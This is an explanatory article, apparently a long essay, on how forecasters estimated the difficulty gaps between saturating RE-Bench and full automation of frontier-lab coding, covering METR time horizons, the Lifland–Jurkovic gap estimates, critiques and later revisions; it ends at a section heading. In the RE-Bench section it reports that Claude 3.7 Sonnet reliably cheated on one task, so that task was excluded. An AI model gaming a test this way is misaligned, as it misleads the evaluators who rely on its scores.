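# From saturated AI research benchmarks to real frontier research engineering: estimating the difficulty gaps and how fast they are crossed

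## RE-Bench, the time-horizon measure and what a difficulty gap is

Research engineers at AI companies write the code that trains new models, run experiments with it, and make both faster. An AI research and development (AI R&D) benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule, so researchers can compare AI systems with one another and with human experts. Forecasters watch these benchmarks because an AI system that could do the engineers' whole job would probably speed up the development of its successors.

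An AI system with a top score on such a benchmark may still be unable to do the job, because benchmark tasks are shorter and tidier than the work inside a frontier laboratory (one of the few companies that build the most capable models). To predict when AI will be able to do the real work, a forecaster therefore has to estimate how much harder that work is and how long AI developers will need to close the gap. The best-known attempt is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario about AI systems that automate AI research. *Timelines Forecast* tries to predict when a leading company will have an AI system that can do any coding task its best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

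They relied on two measures from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. RE-Bench is a benchmark of AI research engineering. The time horizon measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete.

### RE-Bench

METR released RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) in November 2024. It consists of seven open-ended machine learning problems, each of which should take a human expert about eight hours. One is to produce a faster GPU kernel. Another is to fine-tune GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by training it further for a particular purpose. Scaling Law Experiment deals with the formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training. In Restricted MLM Architecture, the task is to build a masked language model (one that learns to fill in hidden words) under restrictions on its design.

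The kernel task is a good example of the work. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, or GPU, the type of chip on which companies train AI models. Training calls the same kernels over and over, so a modest saving in running time adds up. The human or AI attempting the task starts with code that works but is slow, then repeatedly changes it and measures the new running time. There is no single correct answer and no natural end to the task. More hours of work lead to a faster kernel, up to the limit set by the hardware.

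Running time is the natural measure for a kernel but makes no sense for a fine-tuned language model, and METR needed to average across tasks. Epoch AI, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, describes the solution: on every task the starting code scores 0 and a baseline set by human experts scores 1. Suppose, with invented figures and the simplest scale that fits those two points, that the starting kernel takes 10 milliseconds and the experts' kernel takes 2. A kernel that takes t milliseconds then scores

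(10 − t) / (10 − 2).

A kernel that runs in 6 milliseconds scores 0.5, and one that runs in 1.2 milliseconds scores 1.1. Scores can therefore exceed 1, but on this scale even a kernel that took no time would score only 1.25. Each task has its own maximum score, and nobody knows exactly what it is.

A score of 1 is well above the typical human result. Lifland and Jurkovic report that the median human expert scored 0.12 after two hours, barely improving on the starting code, and 0.66 after eight, still short of the reference solution. The time allowed therefore matters a great deal in any comparison. An AI system that scores 0.3 beats the median human given two hours but clearly loses to the median human given eight.

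AI systems also gain a good deal from Best-of-K, which means running K independent attempts at a task and keeping the one with the best score. If one attempt in ten finds a strong solution, ten attempts will find at least one about 65% of the time. A fixed time budget can go into one long attempt or many short ones. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast episode with METR's Neev Parikh, puts the leading models of 2024 between the 10th and 40th percentile of professional human researchers over eight hours. Taking the best of several runs raised their ranking significantly, though not to the level of the top experts. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, OpenAI's o4-mini passed the median human across five of the tasks in 2025, but it had a total of 32 hours for each.

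Lifland and Jurkovic accepted Best-of-K because the human experts could also check their score while they worked. They also required that the AI system's computing power cost no more than the wages of a human who reaches the same result. These terms seem reasonable for comparing AI systems with humans on the benchmark. But a good result under them is weaker evidence that the system could work without the scoring program, because Best-of-K needs a way to pick the best attempt. RE-Bench scores each attempt automatically, whereas an engineer with ten candidate designs for a training pipeline and no automatic score would have to evaluate all ten.

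### Why the forecasters set saturation at 1.5

A benchmark saturates when it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. A test with right and wrong answers saturates somewhere near 100%. RE-Bench has no maximum score, so Lifland and Jurkovic had to choose the score at which to count it as saturated.

They first dropped two of the seven tasks. They dropped Scaling Law Experiment because a model can do well on it by luck, and Best-of-K almost automatically turns luck into a high score. They dropped Restricted MLM Architecture because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in early 2025, reliably cheated at it, and METR had not yet found a prompt that made the model attempt the task honestly. With Best-of-K, the same model scored roughly 0.6 on the remaining five tasks, the best score at the time.

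METR had published an estimated range for the highest achievable score on each task. The forecasters averaged the midpoints of these ranges and got 1.67, then set saturation at 1.5 to be sure that the target was reachable. A score of 1.5 beats about 95% of individual human runs (the 90th percentile is around 1.22), and the forecasters judged it to be about what the best human would average. Fewer than 5% of experts would average above 1.5 over all the tasks, because some of the high runs come from luck and some from tasks on which high scores are easier to get.

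The 1.5 threshold is less precise than it looks, because estimates of the maximum possible score vary. The average of the estimated ceilings is 1.67 using their midpoints, but Epoch AI used their upper ends and got 1.82, and *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* puts the maximum at around 2.0. The 1.67 also covers all seven tasks, while the forecast uses only five. The midpoints run from about 1.2 to 2.3, so the five-task average could be anywhere between 1.4 and 1.8 depending on which two tasks are dropped, and at the low end of that range a score of 1.5 would be unreachable. These uncertainties don't make 1.5 a bad choice, but they do mean that "saturated" here is best read as "about as good as the best human expert with a day to spend" rather than "no room left to improve".

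### The time horizon

RE-Bench covers one kind of work at one length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a person, so that AI systems can be compared over a much wider range of difficulty. Its suite has 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Jobs like rewriting a financial backtesting tool to run 30 times faster on a GPU take eight hours. The suite also includes the RE-Bench tasks, and METR counts each as eight hours long.

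METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. It took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, except for 21 tasks whose length its researchers had to estimate. Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and METR recorded every attempt as a success or a failure. An attempt at a RE-Bench task counts as a success if it reaches the average score of humans who worked for seven to nine hours. This scoring discards useful information about partial progress, which METR designed the RE-Bench tasks to reward.

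Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. For each AI system METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0, to the success rate against the logarithm of task length:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted for each system. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the paper gives a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Across models, the 80% horizon is roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon.

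A worked example shows how much the choice of reliability level matters. Lifland guessed that an AI system that saturates RE-Bench would succeed on 60% of eight-hour tasks, measured against the best human. He chose a figure above 50% because a score can fall further below 1.5 than it can rise above it, so a system with uneven skills has to win more often than it loses to average 1.5. The next step is to estimate this system's 80% horizon.

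With natural logarithms the formula above has a simple equivalent: the odds of success are (h/t)^β. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of h, then 5^β = 4, which gives β ≈ 0.86. A success rate of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, so

(h/8)^0.86 = 1.5, and h ≈ 12.8 hours.

A fifth of that is about 2.6 hours. So a system that matches the best human, on average, on scored tasks over a working day would meet METR's 80% reliability threshold only on tasks of up to two or three hours. Lifland and Jurkovic reached almost the same median, about 2.5 hours, with a rougher method and very wide ranges of half an hour to 15 hours for Lifland and half an hour to 12 hours for Jurkovic.

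They were right to be that unsure. If the 80% horizon were a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it nearly was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the answer would be 3 hours. The 60% is a larger source of doubt, because it is a guess about how often the system would match the best human, whereas METR's pass mark on RE-Bench is the average human. A system that averaged 1.5 would presumably reach that lower mark more than 60% of the time, so its horizon on METR's scale would be longer.

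METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, addresses two common misreadings of the measure. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for the tasks, not the time the system works, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The system's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A higher horizon therefore means that the system can do more kinds of task reliably, though it may still always fail at other kinds of the same length.

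Task lengths on METR's scale also depend on who was timed. The people METR timed had no prior context for each task, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. An engineer who already knows the codebase would often be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues gave some issues from METR's own code to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. An eight-hour task on METR's scale can therefore take much less time for the person whose job it is.

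The scores and horizons given so far are out of date, but they still matter because the forecasts of April 2025 start from them. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 1.13 on the five RE-Bench tasks, according to Epoch AI, against 0.61 for the best model a year earlier. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the time-horizon suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it had human timings for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

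### Two targets: the superhuman coder and the automated coder

The best-known forecasts have used two end points that sound alike. The target in AI 2027 is the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic define this as an AI system that a company could use, with 5% of its computing power, to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each completing coding tasks on average 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A laboratory with 200 research engineers could then run 6,000 agents, which together would do as much coding as 180,000 copies of its best engineer. "Coding" includes carrying out experiments but not having the ideas or deciding which experiments to run, a skill that forecasters call research taste.

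In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, adopted a less demanding main coding milestone in *AI Futures Model* (2025). This milestone is the automated coder, an AI system that can replace a laboratory's entire coding staff. In the thought experiment that defines it, a present-day laboratory gives the system 5% of the computing power and sends all the human coders home. The system qualifies if the work goes as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI.

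In the laboratory of 200 engineers, the automated coder has to match the engineers it replaces, and the superhuman coder has to do at least 900 times as much as they do (the equivalent of 30 times as many engineers, each working 30 times as fast). Both must cover the full range of coding work. They differ mostly in speed and cost, so a company could have an automated coder for some time before it had a superhuman one. A date for the first can't be used to check a date for the second directly, although readers often treat the two as one forecast that has slipped.

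### Why a top score leaves a gap

Both targets are far from what RE-Bench tests. Its tasks last eight hours, while Lifland thought that very difficult coding projects at a laboratory take people about six months. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that a typical RE-Bench solution changes about 250 lines of code, in files that total about 500, while Epoch AI estimates that real AI research involves millions of lines. RE-Bench's instructions state exactly what to improve, whereas an engineer at work may get a vague request and have to find out what the project should deliver. RE-Bench also lets participants check their score at any time. In METR's original tests, the AI agents ran the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, and the human experts ran it between three and four times. The agents succeeded partly by repeatedly adjusting the initial settings and keeping the changes that helped, a method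 that fails when no program can measure whether a change was an improvement.

Each of these differences is a difficulty gap, a way in which the real work is harder than the benchmark. An AI system may still have to cross these gaps after it reaches the top score. Lifland and Jurkovic expected that the first systems to saturate RE-Bench would need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks, though they might sometimes do hours of work with little help. The forecasters then named seven gaps between such a system and a superhuman coder and estimated the size of each in months.

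## The view that the gaps can be listed, sized in months and added

The benchmarks-and-gaps method forecasts when AI will be able to do all of a frontier laboratory's coding by splitting the question into smaller ones. Lifland and Jurkovic first forecast when RE-Bench will saturate. They then estimate how much more AI progress it will take to cross each of the seven gaps, add up the estimates and convert the total into a date.

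For the first step, the forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to the record RE-Bench scores, assuming that scores would level off at around 2.0. The curve reached 1.5 in 2026. Each forecaster then gave a range that he thought had an 80% chance of containing the true saturation date. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The simulation draws its saturation dates from these ranges and does not use the curve, which critics later objected to.

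### Why each gap builds on the one before

METR's paper on RE-Bench lists four kinds of difference between its tasks and real AI research: length (time horizon), the size of the codebase (engineering complexity), the lack of an automatic score (feedback loops) and the need to fit together with other projects (parallel projects). Lifland and Jurkovic added two more. Engineers at a frontier laboratory need specialised skills for that company's own projects (specialization), and a superhuman coder also has to be much faster and cheaper than those engineers (cost and speed). The seventh gap, "other", allows for difficulties that nobody had thought of.

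Each gap has a milestone, an ability that would show that AI had crossed it, and each milestone includes all the earlier ones. To reach the feedback milestone, for instance, an AI system has to complete month-long projects, in files that total half a million lines, without tests to check its work against.

The forecasters can add the gaps only because they nested the milestones in this way. If the milestones were separate abilities, AI developers could work on all of them at once, and the total time would be that of the slowest gap, not the sum of all the gaps. AI has to reach nested milestones in order, and the time between one and the next can't be negative. Nesting also helps avoid double counting. Practice on long projects probably helps an AI system cope with vague instructions, so the feedback estimate should cover only the difficulty that remains once the system can handle long projects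 in large codebases.

Because each milestone includes the earlier ones, almost every estimate concerns an AI system that doesn't exist yet. For example, a forecaster has to imagine a system that can do everything up to the third milestone and then guess how far it is from the fourth. The size of each gap also depends on the order of the list. The gap for parallel projects is small mainly because it comes fourth, after gaps that require most of the same skills.

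Time horizon is a partial exception to the nesting. Once AI crosses any other gap, that gap's requirement stays the same for all later milestones. But time horizon is a general measure of difficulty, because tasks that get harder in other ways usually take people longer too. So Lifland and Jurkovic raise the required horizon as AI crosses the later gaps. Their rough guess is that it rises from about one month at the first milestone to about six months at the end.

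The forecasters measured all the gaps in 2024-months. A 2024-month is the amount of AI progress made in one month at the pace of 2024. It includes progress from both extra computing power and better algorithms, and the forecasters assumed that each contributed half. A gap of six 2024-months would take three calendar months if AI progress ran at twice its 2024 pace. With this unit, a forecaster can judge how hard a gap is without also judging how much AI tools will be speeding up research by then.

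| Gap | Milestone | Lifland: median and 80% interval (2024-months) | Jurkovic: median and 80% interval (2024-months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete a wide variety of AI R&D software projects that take people about a month, with 80% reliability and at human cost and speed. Projects change up to 10,000 lines of code in files of up to 20,000 lines in total, and come with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 (1 to 125) |
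| Engineering complexity | The same, but with changes to more than 20,000 lines in files that total more than 500,000 | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 (0.5 to 18) |
| Feedback loops | The same, but with no tests and only a vague description of what the project should deliver | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 (0.5 to 18) |
| Parallel projects | The same, but on separate projects whose codebases have to work together | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 (0.5 to 3) |
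| Specialization | The same, but on the exact projects that frontier laboratories pursue | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 (0.1 to 2) |
| Cost and speed | The same, but with 30 times as many agents as the laboratory has engineers, each working 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 (1 to 36) |
| Other | Superhuman coder achieved | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 (0.5 to 18) |

The milestones are testable in principle. A researcher could build a benchmark of month-long projects in large codebases and see whether an AI system passes it. No such benchmark existed in April 2025, and Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI systems to saturate all the relevant existing benchmarks before reaching these milestones.

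The time-horizon estimate comes from a simulation. Each of the other six gaps follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of its size follows a bell curve. A lognormal quantity can't be negative, and it has a long tail of high values. Its median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the 80% interval. For Lifland's feedback gap this is

√(0.8 × 45) = 6 months.

So the medians in the table aren't independent judgements about the most likely case. If Lifland had put the top of his feedback interval at 90 months instead of 45, the median would have risen to 8.5 months, even if only his view of the worst case had changed.

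### How they sized the time-horizon gap

The first gap is the largest in both Lifland's and Jurkovic's forecasts. They sized it by estimating how many times the time horizon has to double and how long each doubling takes.

The starting point is the 80% time horizon of a system that saturates RE-Bench, which is about 2.7 hours at the middle of Lifland's range. The end point is the horizon needed for the first milestone. That milestone involves projects of about a month, or 160 working hours, but the forecasters weren't sure AI would need a horizon that long, so they gave a range of 8 to 1,000 hours. The middle of that range is about 89 hours, a little over two working weeks. Going from 2.7 hours to 89 is a 33-fold increase, or about five doublings.

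METR's data suggested a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on about 4.5 months as of March 2025. For the period after saturation, they shortened this to about three months, with an interval from half a month to 18 months. They did so partly because doublings might have become faster by then, and partly because an AI system with a long enough horizon on METR's tasks would probably exceed the milestone's requirements in other respects, such as coping with poor feedback, and so pass the milestone somewhat earlier than the trend implies. They also widened the interval because RE-Bench tasks make up only a small part of METR's suite, and the trend for the whole suite might not apply to them.

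Five doublings at three months each take 15 months, but Lifland's published median is 18. The simulation also lets the doubling time change, which should lower the median. Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth is superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and only a 10% chance that each doubling takes 10% longer. Starting from three months, five doublings take 12.3 months in the first case and 18.3 in the second. Because the first case is much more likely, the mixture should give less than 15 months. The extra three months presumably come from the way the simulation combines its wide ranges. For Jurkovic, who put the starting horizon slightly lower, a constant doubling time gives 15.6 months, close to his published 16.

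A difference of three months is small next to the 80% interval, which runs from two months to twelve years. Uncertainty in the doubling time alone means that five doublings could take anywhere from 2.5 to 90 months. The required horizon matters less, since raising it from 89 hours to a full working month would add most of one doubling and bring the hand calculation to 17.6 months.

### Engineering complexity

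Lifland and Jurkovic concluded from a rough analysis of METR's tasks that the number of lines changed and the number of lines in the files both grow in proportion to the time horizon. On RE-Bench, these numbers are about 250 and 500. A month of work is 20 times as long as a working day, and they estimated that a month-long task involves changing about 10,000 lines in files of 20,000.

These figures are twice what the numbers behind them imply, since 20 × 250 is 5,000 and 20 × 500 is 10,000. Starting from the lower figures would add one doubling to the engineering gap, or about a month and a half by Lifland's estimate.

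The engineering milestone requires twice as many changed lines as the first milestone (20,000 instead of 10,000) and 25 times as many lines in the files (500,000 instead of 20,000). Lifland thought the number of changed lines mattered more, and guessed that the two increases together were equivalent in difficulty to a fourfold increase in both, or two doublings. He expected each doubling to take about three months by this stage, or six months in total. He cut this to three months because the lines of code would double faster if the tasks didn't also become harder in other ways. He then multiplied and divided by six to get an interval from half a month to 18 months. Jurkovic adopted the same reasoning and numbers.

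Guessing two doublings means giving almost three quarters of the weight to the lines changed. A forecaster who thought that only the size of the files mattered would count 4.6 doublings, since 2 to the power of 4.6 is roughly 25, and get about seven months instead of three. An engineer who has had to find one faulty line in half a million might well prefer the larger number, which is still comfortably inside the published interval.

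A physicist who blogs as titotal (2025) objects in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the three-month doubling time conflicts with the rest of the simulation. Three months is the median doubling time when RE-Bench saturates. In the superexponential case, it should have shrunk before AI reaches the engineering gap, to 1.2 months by titotal's count of eight doublings. The inconsistency is real, though the median figures imply only five doublings, which gives a doubling time of about 1.8 months. Correcting it shrinks the gap from 3 months to about 1.7 and so brings the superhuman coder slightly closer.

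### Feedback loops

Lifland's intuition was that vague requests and missing tests shouldn't be a large extra obstacle for a system that can already carry out month-long projects, because such projects contain many vague sub-tasks. But he had repeatedly seen fast progress on tasks that are easy to check, with less real-world effect than he would have expected. He thought AI systems might keep getting better at such tasks largely through trial and error rather than general reasoning that would carry over to vaguer ones.

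His estimate is a chain of three guesses:

1. Taking away Best-of-K and other intermediate feedback on RE-Bench would set AI back by 1 to 18 months.
2. Such a setback covers only 5% to 50% of the distance to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, so the full distance is several times longer.
3. By the time AI has crossed the earlier gaps it will already have covered 50% to 90% of that distance, so only 10% to 50% of it remains.

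He asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine the ranges, and it returned 0.8 to 45 months. The result can be checked by hand. In the write-up Lifland gives the multiplier for the second guess as 2 to 10, but 5% of the way implies a multiplier of 20. If each range is an independent lognormal and the multiplier runs from 2 to 20, the median is

√(1 × 18) × √(2 × 20) × √(0.1 × 0.5) = 4.24 × 6.32 × 0.224 = 6.0 months,

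and the 80% interval comes out at exactly 0.8 to 45. With 10 as the upper multiplier, the median would be 4.2 months and the interval about 0.7 to 27. So the "10" looks like a slip in the text that didn't affect the forecast. The arithmetic is sound, but each of the three ranges that went into it is a guess.

Jurkovic relied more on data. He estimated that Best-of-K adds the equivalent of 4 to 8 months of progress to RE-Bench scores and captures about a third of the feedback gap, which puts the whole gap at 12 to 24 months. He expected AI to have covered half of that by the time it could do very long projects in large codebases, leaving 6 to 12 months.

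Jurkovic also asked how far progress on messier tasks lagged behind progress on less messy ones. Messiness is METR's label for features of real work that tidy tasks lack, such as unclear goals and the absence of an automatic check, and METR had split its tasks into a messier and a less messy half. Among tasks of under an hour, the best success rate on the messier half was around 60%, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached in February 2025. A version of GPT-4 had passed that rate on the less messy half 15 months earlier, in November 2023. Among tasks of over an hour, the best rate on the messier half was only about 10%, which OpenAI's o1 reached in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o had passed it on the less messy half. He considered the longer tasks more representative of the work in question.

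His final median was three months, lower than any of these calculations. The one reason he gave was that training on tasks with easy checks might carry over well to tasks without them, and he called the number mostly an intuitive guess. The calculated values all fall in the upper half of his interval (0.5 to 18 months). Someone who took the data at face value would put the gap at 6 to 12 months, closer to Lifland's estimate. Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that future forecasts use messiness alongside or instead of this milestone, but said they had run out of time to do so themselves.

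### The remaining gaps

The next two gaps are small. Lifland thought that a system able to change files totalling 100,000 lines on very long tasks would already have most of the skills needed to handle several interacting projects, and he estimated that gap at 1.4 months. He thought specialization was a little harder, at 1.7 months. Jurkovic estimated the specialization gap at only 0.4 months, because fine-tuning a model for a company's internal tasks isn't difficult and AI systems are likely to be best at work relevant to AI research.

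Cost and speed is the second-largest gap in both lists. By this stage AI can do everything that the laboratory's engineers do, at about the same cost and speed as a human, but a superhuman coder has to be 30 times as fast, with 30 agents for every engineer. Lifland treated this mainly as a question of how quickly prices fall. Epoch AI had found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance on various benchmarks fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50, or 200 for trends that began in 2024 or later. He expected the cost of agents to fall even faster, partly because an agent can also learn to finish a task with less text. On RE-Bench, a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the older one at roughly a tenth of the cost after about four months, a rate of 1,000-fold a year, though he discounted that as an unusually large jump.

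Lifland settled on costs falling between 10-fold and 10,000-fold a year, so a 30-fold fall takes between about four months and a year and a half. However, an agent can become cheaper without becoming faster, because the price per second of running it may fall. A task that costs 30 times less takes 30 times less time only if that price stays the same. Because he was unsure whether it would, Lifland widened the range to between 0.2 and 3 years, and then to between 0.1 and 4 years "for good measure". The final range became the interval of 1 to 48 months, which gives the 6.9-month median.

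In a note added to the forecast in December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that this reasoning contained a mistake. Lifland had asked how long it would take to become 30 times faster and 30 times cheaper per task, but the target is 30 times the speed and 30 times as many copies. If the whole 30-fold saving goes into speed, the laboratory gets a much faster agent but no extra copies.

The corrected calculation converts everything into parallel labour, meaning the number of ordinary-speed workers that would get as much done. One worker at ten times the normal speed is worth more than ten workers side by side, since some steps have to wait for others. The note assumes that such a worker is worth 10², or 100. A superhuman coder therefore needs 30 × 30² = 27,000 times as much parallel labour as the human-speed system. On the RE-Bench trend, speed rises tenfold every four months, so parallel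 labour rises 100-fold every four months, or a million-fold in a year. The time needed is

log(27,000) / log(1,000,000) ≈ 0.74 years,

or about nine months. The trend in Epoch AI's data is slower and gives 1.87 years, or about 22 months. The geometric mean of the two results is 14 months, twice the published median. Using it would add about seven months to Lifland's total, more than the engineering and parallel-project gaps combined.

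Jurkovic broadly agreed with Lifland's original reasoning and added some examples. GPT-4o mini performed about as well on benchmarks as GPT-4 had a year and a half earlier, at 1/100 to 1/200 of the price. He read this as a tenfold fall per year, although the prices he quotes imply more than twentyfold per year. His best guess was that the first systems with the right abilities would need to become 10 to 100 times cheaper to cost less per hour than an engineer, which would take one to two years at a tenfold rate. He also thought developers might never let costs get that high, in which case the gap would hardly exist. His median of six months is a compromise between these possibilities.

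Neither forecaster gave a derivation for the last gap. It covers unknown difficulties, and Lifland allowed 5.5 months for them and Jurkovic three.

Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data for time horizon and for cost and speed than for the other gaps, which they estimated much less rigorously. Those two gaps account for 24.9 months in Lifland's list, and the other five add up to 17.6. The feedback gap has the widest interval of the five.

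### Adding the gaps together

The medians add up to 42.5 months for Lifland and 32.6 for Jurkovic. These totals are useful for comparing the two forecasters, but they aren't the median times that the model implies. Gap sizes are skewed, so they can exceed the median by far more than they can fall short of it, and the median of a sum of such quantities is usually higher than the sum of their medians.

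Suppose, for example, that two gaps each have an equal chance of taking 1, 6 or 36 months. The median for each is 6, so the medians add up to 12. Of the nine equally likely combinations, only four total 12 months or less (1 + 1, 1 + 6, 6 + 1 and 6 + 6). In the other five, at least one gap takes 36 months, so the total is at least 37. The total is therefore more likely than not to exceed 12 months, although neither gap is likely to take more than 6.

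Lifland's feedback gap is skewed in the same way. The middle 80% of a bell curve is 2.56 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation of the gap's logarithm is

σ = ln(45 / 0.8) / 2.56 ≈ 1.57.

The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). For the feedback gap this factor is about 3.4, so the median is 6 months but the mean is about 21. The medians of Lifland's six lognormal gaps add up to 24.5 months, and their means add up to about 68.

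How far the median total rises above 24.5 depends on whether long gaps tend to occur together. In the invented example, suppose the two gaps always take the same time. The possible totals are then 2, 12 and 72 months, and the median is 12 again. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the gaps are related, since if AI finds large codebases hard, it probably also finds vague instructions hard. Each run of their simulation draws one number per gap from bell curves with a correlation of 0.7 (a correlation of 1 would put every gap at the same percentile, and 0 would make the gaps unrelated). It converts each number to a percentile and uses the size of the gap at that percentile. Suppose a run puts Lifland's engineering gap at its 90th percentile, which is 18 months. The feedback gap in the same run will typically be near its 82nd percentile, which is about 25 months, compared with a median of 6.

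With this correlation, a rough calculation puts the median total for Lifland's six gaps at about 30 months, compared with 24.5 from simple addition. The correlation also makes extreme totals more likely, since a run with one very long gap will probably have several. Such runs account for much of the width of the published intervals. The correlation is a judgement, because nobody has yet seen AI systems cross most of these gaps.

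### The published dates

The model converts the total from 2024-months to a date by starting at the saturation of RE-Bench and moving forward day by day. Progress speeds up as AI systems help more with research, and slows after about 2028 as investment and the number of researchers grow more slowly. The model then subtracts about a month because companies' internal systems are more capable than the ones they release. Lifland and Jurkovic published the results in April 2025, and Lifland revised his own in May.

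| Forecast for the first superhuman coder | Lifland: median and 80% interval | Jurkovic: median and 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) | No update |
| Time horizon only, April 2025 | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) |
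| Time horizon only, May 2025 | February 2029 (April 2026 to 2052) | No update |
| All things considered, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |

The last row includes each forecaster's adjustment for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch, a company that contributed to the project, expected every gap except the first to be larger and gave later dates.

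In Lifland's April forecast the most likely year was 2027, but his median, the date by which he gave even odds, was the end of 2028. This difference too comes from skewed estimates. The most likely year is one in which nothing goes badly wrong, and the long tail of bad cases pulls the median later. AI 2027 has its superhuman coder arrive in Lifland's most likely year, and readers who take that year as his median are mistaken.

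The published date also depends heavily on the assumed speed-up from AI. According to titotal, Lifland's median time to saturation was about 1.8 years, which puts saturation in early 2027. Adding 42.5 months at the 2024 pace gives the second half of 2030, well after the published median of December 2028. When titotal compared Lifland's simulation with and without help from AI, the median without it was four years later, around the end of 2032. That is about two years later than simple addition gives, because of the skew and the slowdown after 2028.

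Lifland's May revision moved his median back by 15 months without changing the size of any of the six lognormal gaps. The largest single change, worth eight months, was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research effort. Other changes concerned growth in the research workforce and in computing power. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic reported a bug in how the simulation phased in help from AI, which affected the median by about nine months. That same month, the AI Futures Project replaced the whole model with one that put full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. Most of the movement came from the forecasters' view of how quickly AI progress would let developers cross the gaps, so the later dates don't show that they had come to see the gaps as larger.

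The corrections to the simpler method, which extends the time-horizon trend alone, were at least as large. In the *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, estimated that all the fixes together moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

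Lifland said in May 2025 that he gave significantly more weight to the benchmarks-and-gaps model than to the simpler one. The simpler model can account for differences between METR's tasks and real work only by changing the required time horizon. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, but he raised the requirement to ten years on METR's tasks, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years. He raised it partly to account for poor feedback and other gaps that METR's tasks don't cover, and partly because the people METR timed were slower than the best engineers. A reader who disagrees with the ten-year figure can't easily tell which of these judgements to dispute. When the gaps are listed separately, a critic can, for example, accept the three months for large codebases but reject the six for feedback.

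The advantage is limited, because the time-horizon trend supplies 18 of Lifland's 42.5 months and Lifland also used it to estimate the size of the engineering gap. As titotal points out, any weakness in the simpler model therefore also affects the more detailed one, though less strongly. In AXRP's episode *50* (August 2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk research, Lifland described the original timelines work as mainly "just a simple extrapolation" with a few additions. He named two big limitations of forecasting from the time horizon: it is very hard to tell how quickly the doublings will speed up, and people disagree wildly about how capable an AI system must be to automate coding.

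## The view that one measure with a higher threshold is enough

A forecaster can extrapolate a single trend, METR's time horizon, instead of estimating each gap separately. The threshold is then a horizon long enough to make up for everything METR's tasks leave out, such as vague instructions, huge codebases and interacting projects.

A short calculation shows when this can work. Suppose that an AI system's horizon on real work is always 1/k of its horizon on METR's tasks, and that the job requires a horizon of H on real work. The system then needs a horizon of k × H on METR's tasks. If each doubling takes T months, the correction delays the forecast by

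T × log₂(k) months.

With k = 10 and METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months, the delay is 23 months. A forecaster can therefore misjudge k by a factor of ten and be wrong by only about two years. But the formula assumes that k stays the same as AI improves. If AI gets better at METR's kind of task faster than it gets better at real work, k grows, and a threshold that looks high enough today may prove too low.

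### METR's line to one working month

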